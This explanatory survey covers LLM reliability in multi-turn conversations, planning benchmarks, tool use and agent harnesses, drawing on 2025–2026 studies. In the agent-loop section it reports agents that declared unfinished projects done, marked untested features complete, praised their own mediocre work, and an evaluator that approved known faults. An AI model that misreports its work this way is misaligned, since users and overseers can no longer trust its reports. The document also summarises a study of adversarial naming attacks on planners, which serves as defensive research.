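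Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from added variability. For the ten scores *S* on an instruction, they defined aptitude *A* and unreliability *U* from the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The paper concludes that the models mostly kept the ability to do the tasks but used it less reliably.

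This measure can overstate the models' performance on the four tasks where each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model succeeds on an instruction in two to eight of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. A fall from eight successes to two would change neither number. So the small drop in aptitude shows that models could still solve most of the tasks occasionally, but a user who asks once may not get a correct answer.

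The scoring also favoured the split conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the version published at the ICLR conference that a model could attempt an answer on every turn and received credit for its best one. It had only one attempt when it was given the whole instruction at once.

Turning off random sampling cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received complete instructions. It helped much less when the instructions were split across turns, where about 30 points remained. In split conversations, small differences in an early reply have more turns in which to grow.

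On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave the requirements over several turns, and 76.6% when the user also restated them all in a final message. It scored 90.9% when that list was the whole conversation. The list contained the same requirements in both cases, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchange, which was still in the context window. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong attempts.

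### What the 2026 retests found

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found larger losses on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They also had a second model call rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the main model answered. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

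| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2's individual task scores with the whole instruction average 91.1, not 92.7. In programming, its score fell from 83.2% to 39.4%, so the improvement Laban's team saw did not extend to every new model.

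*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported smaller gaps on all six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with whole instructions but not the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same mismatch between scores and losses in question answering, and giving models a search tool didn't remove the loss. Newer models seem to handle split instructions better overall, but a high score with whole instructions doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do in conversation.

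### When earlier replies do harm

Liu and colleagues argue that the models misinterpret what the user wants rather than forget what was said. Adding Mem0, a memory system, to GPT-4o mini raised its score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, because the facts it retrieved were already in the conversation. On their account, the model assumes the user means what an average user would mean, and it treats that assumption as confirmed if the user moves on without correcting it.

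The paper further claims that the conversation lacks the information needed to recover the user's intention, and that bigger models and better training therefore can't solve the problem. Its results count against this. The rewriting call was given the same conversation, plus some general rules learned from past failures, and recovered more than 20 points on average. One of the rules was to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies.

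Training can also help. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems given in pieces to train models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. Accuracy improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents, though the training included neither. The trained models also beat ordinary ones when both had the full history, so the training seems to have taught them to read conversations better as well as summarize them.

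If a model's own replies mislead it, removing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by taking finished conversations, replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged." and having the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, because large gains and losses cancelled out. Scores on calling software functions rose by 22.3 points, while programming scores fell by 13.3, perhaps because the model could no longer see the code it was supposed to revise. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change corrected the final answer in 303 of 595 failed conversations and made it wrong in 195 of 1,329 successful ones.

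When replies were replaced one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result in 64% of the conversations. Some of that is luck, since an unchanged conversation can also turn out better when rerun. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, each edit was compared with a plain rerun, and the edits gained 8.5 points on average. The harmful replies could come early or late, so a program can't reliably remove them by deleting the oldest ones.

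Real conversations depend less on earlier replies than these tests do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs and classified 36% of follow-up messages as understandable on their own. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, leaving about an eighth of the text, another model often judged the resulting answers to be as good or better. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for a different method. The model wrote a correct program when the old code was left out, but when it was included, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new program.

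For users, Laban's team recommends having the model summarize all the requests so far and starting a new conversation from that summary. A user should check the summary first, because the model may have listed one of its own wrong assumptions as a requirement.

### Old values and running totals

Outdated facts can interfere with current ones even if the model never made a mistake. A patient's record might give blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a nurse asks for the latest reading. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this by updating 46 categories with between 3 and 400 successive values each, then asking the model for the last value in each category.

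Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were old values. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Telling the model to ignore earlier values barely helped. Accuracy fell less in larger models, but not in models with longer context windows.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) blames attention, which has no way to shut out an old entry completely. The softmax in the attention formula gives every earlier token some positive weight. Suppose the latest value scores 5 points higher than each of *m* old ones. Its share of the attention is then

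$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+m}$$

which is 98% with 3 old values but only 27% with 399. A real model has many attention heads and layers, and it can learn to give the latest value a much bigger lead, so this is a tendency and not a fixed limit. The better results of larger models fit that reading.

With later models, the problem appears in longer texts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of tests in which a model must find one of several similar items in a long text, reports a score of 98.2% for GPT-5.2 on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 can read up to a million tokens, but its accuracy declined beyond 256,000.

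Picking out the latest value is easier than calculating a total that the text never states. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the starting scores of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one person's final score. For example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2, then loses 3, and ends with 12. The whole list stayed in view, but the models had to reply with just the number.

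The models got 84.9% of single-step sums right, but only 31.7% of the problems with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got above 10%. Some of the errors were failures to follow the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran into the 16-token limit on every one of the longer problems, so its score of zero there doesn't measure its arithmetic. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 solved 56 of the 60 shorter problems but only 21 of the 140 longer ones.

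When Hou and colleagues asked the models to write out their steps on the same short problems and allowed 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 88.0%. Raising the token limit without asking for steps changed accuracy much less. The models had all the information from the start, but most needed to write down the intermediate scores to use it.

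## Planning many steps ahead, with and without tools

Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A model writes this plan out, whereas it may choose a rhyme inside the network before writing it. A program can carry out the plan's actions one at a time and find the first one that breaks a rule.

### What makes a plan valid

Formally, a planning problem has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> and a set of goal states *G*. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out. A rule γ gives the state that an action leads to, and it is undefined if the preconditions don't hold. A plan *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>T</sub>* is valid if

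$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t)\ \text{is defined for every } t\le T,\quad\text{and}\quad s_T\in G$$

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the hand can hold only one block and can't take a block that has another on top.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

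1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The plan fails without the second action, because the hand is still holding C and can't pick up B. A plan can also be legal at every step and still go wrong. If the planner starts by putting A on B, which is half of the goal, it has to take A off again to get B onto C.

Long plans require very reliable steps. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

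### Kambhampati's case

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models retrieve something close to a plan in their training data instead of working one out. It reports that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans had no illegal steps and reached the goal.

Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems when the actions and objects had ordinary names, but none when the names were misleading. Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, programs that search through possible action sequences, because they treat names as arbitrary labels.

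Kambhampati and colleagues also note that a model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is, and conclude that it can't be reasoning in a principled way. That argument works for a single forward pass, but not for a model that reasons in writing before answering.

They suggest that people overrate models because they mistake knowing what belongs in a plan for being able to fit the parts together. A wedding plan can list the right caterer, florist and band and still book two of them into the same room at the same hour, an error that can go unnoticed until someone tries to follow the plan.

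Their remedy is a generate-and-check design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes a plan and one or more checkers test it. For formal problems, the main checker can be VAL, a program that validates plans against a description of the actions. If the plan fails, the model gets a list of the plan's faults and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct according to the description, but the design can't ensure that the model will ever propose one.

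Within 15 rounds, this raised success to 82% in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 alone had solved about a third of the problems, and to 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. In Blocksworld with misleading names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a solution. On a travel-planning benchmark, a similar loop raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 0.7% with the best prompting methods to only about 4%.

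Kambhampati and colleagues accept that when a classical planner can solve a problem, it takes far less computation than a language model. They see a role for language models when nobody has written a formal description of the problem, since a model can help write both the description and the programs that check plans.

### From PlanBench to the planning competition

Much of this evidence comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022), a benchmark that uses the kinds of domains found in planning competitions. Language models of the time did poorly on it. *ACPBench* (2024) later tested seven skills that planning requires. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (February 2025) still found 20 models to be poor at planning and recommended classical planners instead.

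*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that the first reasoning models did much better than their predecessors but remained unreliable on larger and renamed problems. It cites a result in which OpenAI's o1-preview recognized only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, and models can now learn to solve almost all problems of that size. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights wrote valid plans for 99.2% of new problems with 3 to 5 blocks after training on similar ones. Harder tests are therefore a better measure of planning ability.

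In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps to solve. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while each classical planner had 30 minutes. The researchers checked the models' plans with the plan validator VAL. They also made a second version of every problem, replacing all the names with random strings.

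| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is no longer tenable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. The classical planners tested included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had both won tracks of the 2023 planning competition. But Gemini did worse than the classical planner LAMA on problems about coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 to LAMA's 34.

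Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. A classical planner that can't solve a problem in time returns no plan, but a language model may return a faulty plan that looks complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a validator would have trouble telling its bad plans from its good ones.

The classical planners also need far less computing power, often finishing in seconds on a single processor core. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still do much better when the plan must be the shortest possible.

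### What renaming shows

When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, while GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 two-fifths fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still often recognized four of the domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. Recognition can't explain most of its success, since it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains overall and also seven fewer in the four it never identified.

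It did write much more reasoning on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Tests with a low token limit may therefore exaggerate the effect of renaming. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens and renamed a growing share of the terms that describe a Blocksworld state, such as "on" and "clear". The shortest solutions stayed the same, but the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, and the model never declined to answer.

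Weaker models can fail completely. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that when language models planned directly, they solved no Blocksworld problems with misleading or nonsense names. Misleading names also lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to generate the names that would most harm a target model's planning. They rewarded it when the target's plan failed and gave a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. These names cut planning success by more than 70% in tests that included o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The target models seemed to understand the renamed domains to some extent but still reasoned worse about them.

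Few real tasks use deliberately misleading names, but many involve company code names and cryptic database fields. Obadinma and Zhu also warn that an attacker could corrupt the names in a planning task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10.

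*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, at around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The paper concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalizes.

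In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault. Each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so an answer for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, and models sometimes cut a list short, explaining that it would get too long. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a boat that holds three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the study counted these cases as failures.

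Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Most of their programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a small number of trials.

The objection to River Crossing was sound, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the length limit doesn't explain the collapse. The full answer for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. In River Crossing, they mostly failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

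*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at Tower of Hanoi from about 8 disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

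In one such failure, reported in *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 legal moves in a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It generated another 40 moves and marked the puzzle as finished after move 63, though a solution needs at least 127.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) got past this by using a separate model call for each move and taking repeated votes until one answer led by a set margin *k*. If each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent and all wrong votes agree, the wrong answer wins with probability

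$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Suppose a model samples answers for each move until one answer leads by a set number of votes, and each sample has a 99% chance of being right. The chance of getting every move right is then about 34% with a required lead of three votes, and about 99% with a lead of four. A system that used this kind of voting completed the puzzle without an error.

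Shojaee and colleagues defend their decision not to allow code by arguing that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data. Writing one is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, just as using software in a calculus exam is weak evidence that a student understands calculus. This is a fair reason to exclude code from a test of unaided reasoning, but it doesn't matter to someone who just wants the right moves, as long as a program can solve the problem.

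### What tools take over

A code interpreter is more reliable than a language model at repeated exact steps. One reason, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that neural networks in general learn smooth functions, but the result of an exact rule can jump. For example, when adding two numbers, raising a column's sum from 9 to 10 also changes the next column. A network tends to blur such jumps, and the errors can grow with each step. An interpreter applies the rule exactly every time, so the model only has to choose the right calculation.

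Tools can also help models handle problems longer than those they trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that lack a transformer's full view of earlier text learned to use a command that lists every place a variable appears. With it, they could trace values through networks of 1,000 linked variables, more than in training.

Web search gives a model facts that aren't stored in its weights. Search and code together raised Claude Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam by four points. That gain is modest compared with the one from checking plans in Blocksworld, partly because answering many of the exam's questions takes more than a missing fact or an exact calculation.

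Tools can help a model only if it uses them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared writing out a plan with acting through tools, using 40 solvable problems and four older models that were not trained to reason at length. A model acting through tools could look up the current state at any time, but one illegal action ended the run.

| Method | Tokens per problem (thousands) | Solved, average of four models (%) | Solved, GPT-4o (%) |
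|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written directly | 1.5 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| Written reasoning, then plan | 4.3 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Self-Refine (the model critiques its own draft) | 7.1 | 34.4 | 57.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32.3 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Acting through tools | 25.6 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| Acting through tools, with a critic | 45.1 | 19.4 | 35.0 |

All four models did worse when they acted than when they planned on paper. Acting should never be harder, because a model can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The models looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of the runs ended with an illegal action. Some of these runs might have recovered if the program had returned an error message instead of stopping.

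The test had only 40 problems, so none of the differences between methods of the same kind is statistically reliable. Models trained to reason at length may also use tools better, so the results are a reason for caution about tool use in general but don't measure how well current products perform.

### Searching and checking

Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, has a model explore several lines of reasoning instead of one. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' version, the model generates three ways to continue each partial plan, scores them from 0 to 10 and keeps the best two, repeating this six times. This used about 22 times as many tokens as writing the plan directly, and three of the four models solved fewer problems with it.

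The scoring is the weak point, because a search can't find a good plan if the model keeps discarding promising starts. Kambhampati and colleagues note that one early demonstration of the method used a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, where simple arithmetic can check an answer. Current reasoning models can try and abandon ideas within their written reasoning, so they have less need for an outside program to manage the search.

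Models have the same difficulty when they try to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kambhampati and colleagues report experiments in which GPT-4 had to colour a network so that no two neighbouring points shared a colour. It did worse when asked to check and revise its own answers, because it failed to recognize correct colourings and ended up replacing them with wrong ones.

The critic in the table was another call to the same model with the same history, and it also got no outside feedback. It barely changed the share of runs that ended in an illegal action. Its rejections used up the limited number of calls, so 15% of runs timed out, compared with 0.6% without the critic.

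A checker with its own source of information can do much better. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps and a checker catches 90% of those errors. If every retry succeeds, the remaining error rate is

$$0.01\times(1-0.90)=0.001$$

or 0.1%. For a plan of 100 steps, that raises the chance of getting everything right from 37% to about 90%, provided that the checker's misses are independent.

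Retries don't always succeed, however. Suppose the 1% consists of steps that the model gets wrong every time, and the checker has a separate 10% chance of missing the error on each attempt. Over 15 attempts, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The final error rate is about 0.8%, only slightly below the original 1%. It would be better to stop after a few rejections and ask a person.

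Adding a second checker that also catches 90% of errors would reduce the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but only if the two checkers' misses are independent. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors.

### Wrong calls and bad results

Tools also introduce new errors. If a model misspells the name of an action, the program can return an error message, and the model can try again. A correctly written call that names the wrong block is worse, because the program may carry it out without returning an error.

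Someone also has to decide when to use a tool. Debnath and colleagues found that a simple calculation from classical planning predicts the length of the shortest plan very well. But a model's success also depends on the names in the problem, so this calculation is not enough to decide which problems to send to a classical planner without data on where that particular model fails.

Models seldom detect that a goal can't be reached. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, they correctly identified an impossible problem in only 32 of 360 runs, and wrongly called a solvable problem impossible in just one of 1,440 runs. When the models acted through tools, they usually continued until they made an illegal move.

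Errors are hardest to spot when a tool works correctly on bad input. An answer based on a web search can repeat a mistake from the page, and a calculator returns the right result for the wrong formula. When a model translates a problem for a classical planner, it may leave out a rule. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) found that such translation worked well for Blocksworld but much less well for Logistics and for Gripper, which involves carrying balls between rooms. Blocksworld is a common tutorial example, while the other two need more care with object types and preconditions.

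In the three-block problem, suppose the model's description omits the rule that a block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can pick it up. A planner could then return a four-action plan: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. But C is still on A, so the three blocks would have to rest on each other in a circle. VAL would accept the plan if it used the same faulty description.

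## Agent loops and the build-up of errors

A valid plan can still fail if, for example, a file has moved or a supplier has sold out. An agent loop deals with such surprises by calling the model again after every action and showing it the result. The loop also gives the model more chances to make mistakes, and a mistake in step 5 becomes part of what the model reads in step 6.

Engineers call the program that runs the loop a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus its harness, which writes the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of the state.

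### One round of the loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why some customers pay sales tax twice.

1. The harness starts a record with the goal, its standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. It calls the model, which reads the record and asks for an action, such as searching the code for "tax".
3. The harness carries out the search.
4. The search returns an observation, here the names of two files that both add tax.
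5. The harness adds the action and the observation to the record and calls the model again.
6. A stopping rule ends the loop, usually when the model replies without asking for another action or when the agent has used up its budget of calls, tokens or money.

If *R* is the record, *a* an action, *o* an observation and π the model, then round *t* is

$$a_t\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid R_{t-1}),\qquad R_t=(R_{t-1},a_t,o_t)$$

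The model's choice depends only on the record, which grows quickly. If each round adds 500 tokens, the record reaches 100,000 tokens after 200 rounds. Because every call includes the whole record, the 200 calls total about 10 million input tokens, most of which the server can read from its cache.

In many harnesses, the loop ends when the model reports that the task is done. For example, a model asked to fix a checkout bug that charges tax twice might remove the tax from one file and report success without placing a test order. The loop would then end even if customers were still being charged twice.

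### From ReAct to handoff files

The usual form of the loop dates from ReAct (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between writing a thought and choosing an action, such as searching Wikipedia. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, made the idea famous by letting GPT-4 set its own subtasks toward a goal the user typed in, but it often got stuck repeating itself. The basic design is still in use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, used a ReAct harness to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

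Tasks that take hours or days can outgrow the context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering report from November 2025, describes agents that tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw that some of the work was done and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

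*TL;DR*, a summary of the report, compares the agents to engineers who work in shifts and leave no notes for the next shift. To fix this, Anthropic had the first session prepare the project for the others. That session wrote a script to set up the software, started a progress log, saved a first version of the code and split the specification into a list of tasks. Later sessions built one feature at a time.

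In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic compared two ways for an agent to continue its work when the context window fills up. With compaction, the same agent carries on from a summary. With a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which gets a file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it came near what it took to be its context limit, a habit the engineers named "context anxiety". Resetting the context fixed this, but compaction didn't. Resets made the harness more complicated and used extra tokens, and anything missing from the handoff file was lost.

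The same engineer then divided the work among three roles. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the program in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent back a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on written criteria for completing it, and one sprint had 27.

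The system used a separate evaluator because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was lenient too. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable, but says this was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

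### Taking the harness apart

The engineer used the same one-sentence prompt to ask a single agent and the full harness to build a video game maker. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The game made with the harness worked, though an oversized wall blocked the player's way.

The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, so the comparison can't show whether the roles or the extra spending caused the difference in results. A fairer test would have given the single agent the same budget, perhaps to cover 20 attempts and a check of each one.

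The engineer first tried cutting the harness down all at once, but this made the results worse without showing why, so the engineer then removed or reduced one part at a time.

| Change to the harness | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No context resets, only compaction | Claude Opus 4.5 | The habit of stopping early had largely gone, so one session could cover the whole build |
| No sprints | Claude Opus 4.6 | The generator still worked coherently for more than two hours |
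| No planner | Claude Opus 4.6 | The generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features |
| Evaluator only at the end | Claude Opus 4.6 | It still found missing functions in hard builds but added little to easier ones |

In one test of the slimmer harness, a four-hour run costing $124 built a browser-based music production program. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After the generator worked on this feedback, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Someone glancing at the screen could easily have missed both faults.

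These are one engineer's judgments from a few runs, without scores or repeated trials. The sprints were also dropped just as a better model came into use, so nobody knows how Opus 4.5 would have done without them. The table supports the more general point in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that those assumptions go out of date.

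The one measured figure for the evaluator comes from Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which describes a grader that checks an agent's output against the developer's criteria. The grader uses a separate context window so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. In Anthropic's tests, it raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary loop, though typically by less, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

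### LeCun's exponent

The best-known version of the argument about accumulating errors comes from LeCun's slides for a 2023 debate at New York University, under the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." If each step is right with probability *p*, all *n* steps are right with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*, so a plan of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a success rate of *s*:

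$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. So the formula that LeCun used to argue that language models are doomed also shows how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in what agents can do.

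Sinha and colleagues name two assumptions behind it: accuracy stays the same throughout the task, with each error independent of the others, and the model never corrects an error.

LeCun applied the formula to single tokens, where it fails. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning would be right less than 1% of the time, yet reasoning models often write that much and answer correctly. Many different tokens would usually work equally well, and a model that has written a wrong number can correct it later.

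Repair changes the arithmetic of actions as well. Suppose an agent's work is sound at the start, each step breaks it with probability *e*, and each step after a break repairs it with probability *r*. The chance that the work is sound after *n* steps is then

$$P_n=\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With no repair, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to LeCun's (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance of breaking and a 20% chance of repair at each step, the work is sound about 95% of the time whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

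But some errors are permanent, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted file without a backup. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of success in the same example falls to about 87% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A loop can therefore run for long if it catches most errors and the harness requires a person's approval before any action the agent can't undo.

Coding suits agents partly because mistakes in code are easy to find and reverse. When a test fails, the agent can see that its last change was wrong and go back to a saved version. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email may not find out about a mistake for weeks.

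### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task simple enough to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

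All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be as low as about 95% per turn to produce that result. The model started well above that, so its accuracy was falling as it went along.

The length of the context or the errors already in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers wrote made-up histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

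Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models became somewhat less accurate as it grew longer, while models with more than 200 billion weights remained almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors every model made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

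Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the problem, but asking the models to check their answers didn't solve it. The versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They may also have relied less on the history, because they worked out each new turn without referring back to their previous answers and the harness dropped their old reasoning.

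Ordinary prompting for a chain of thought, without that training, left the effect in place.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. Results with reasoning varied widely.

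| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the errors were independent and went uncorrected, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini's one in 540. All four models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

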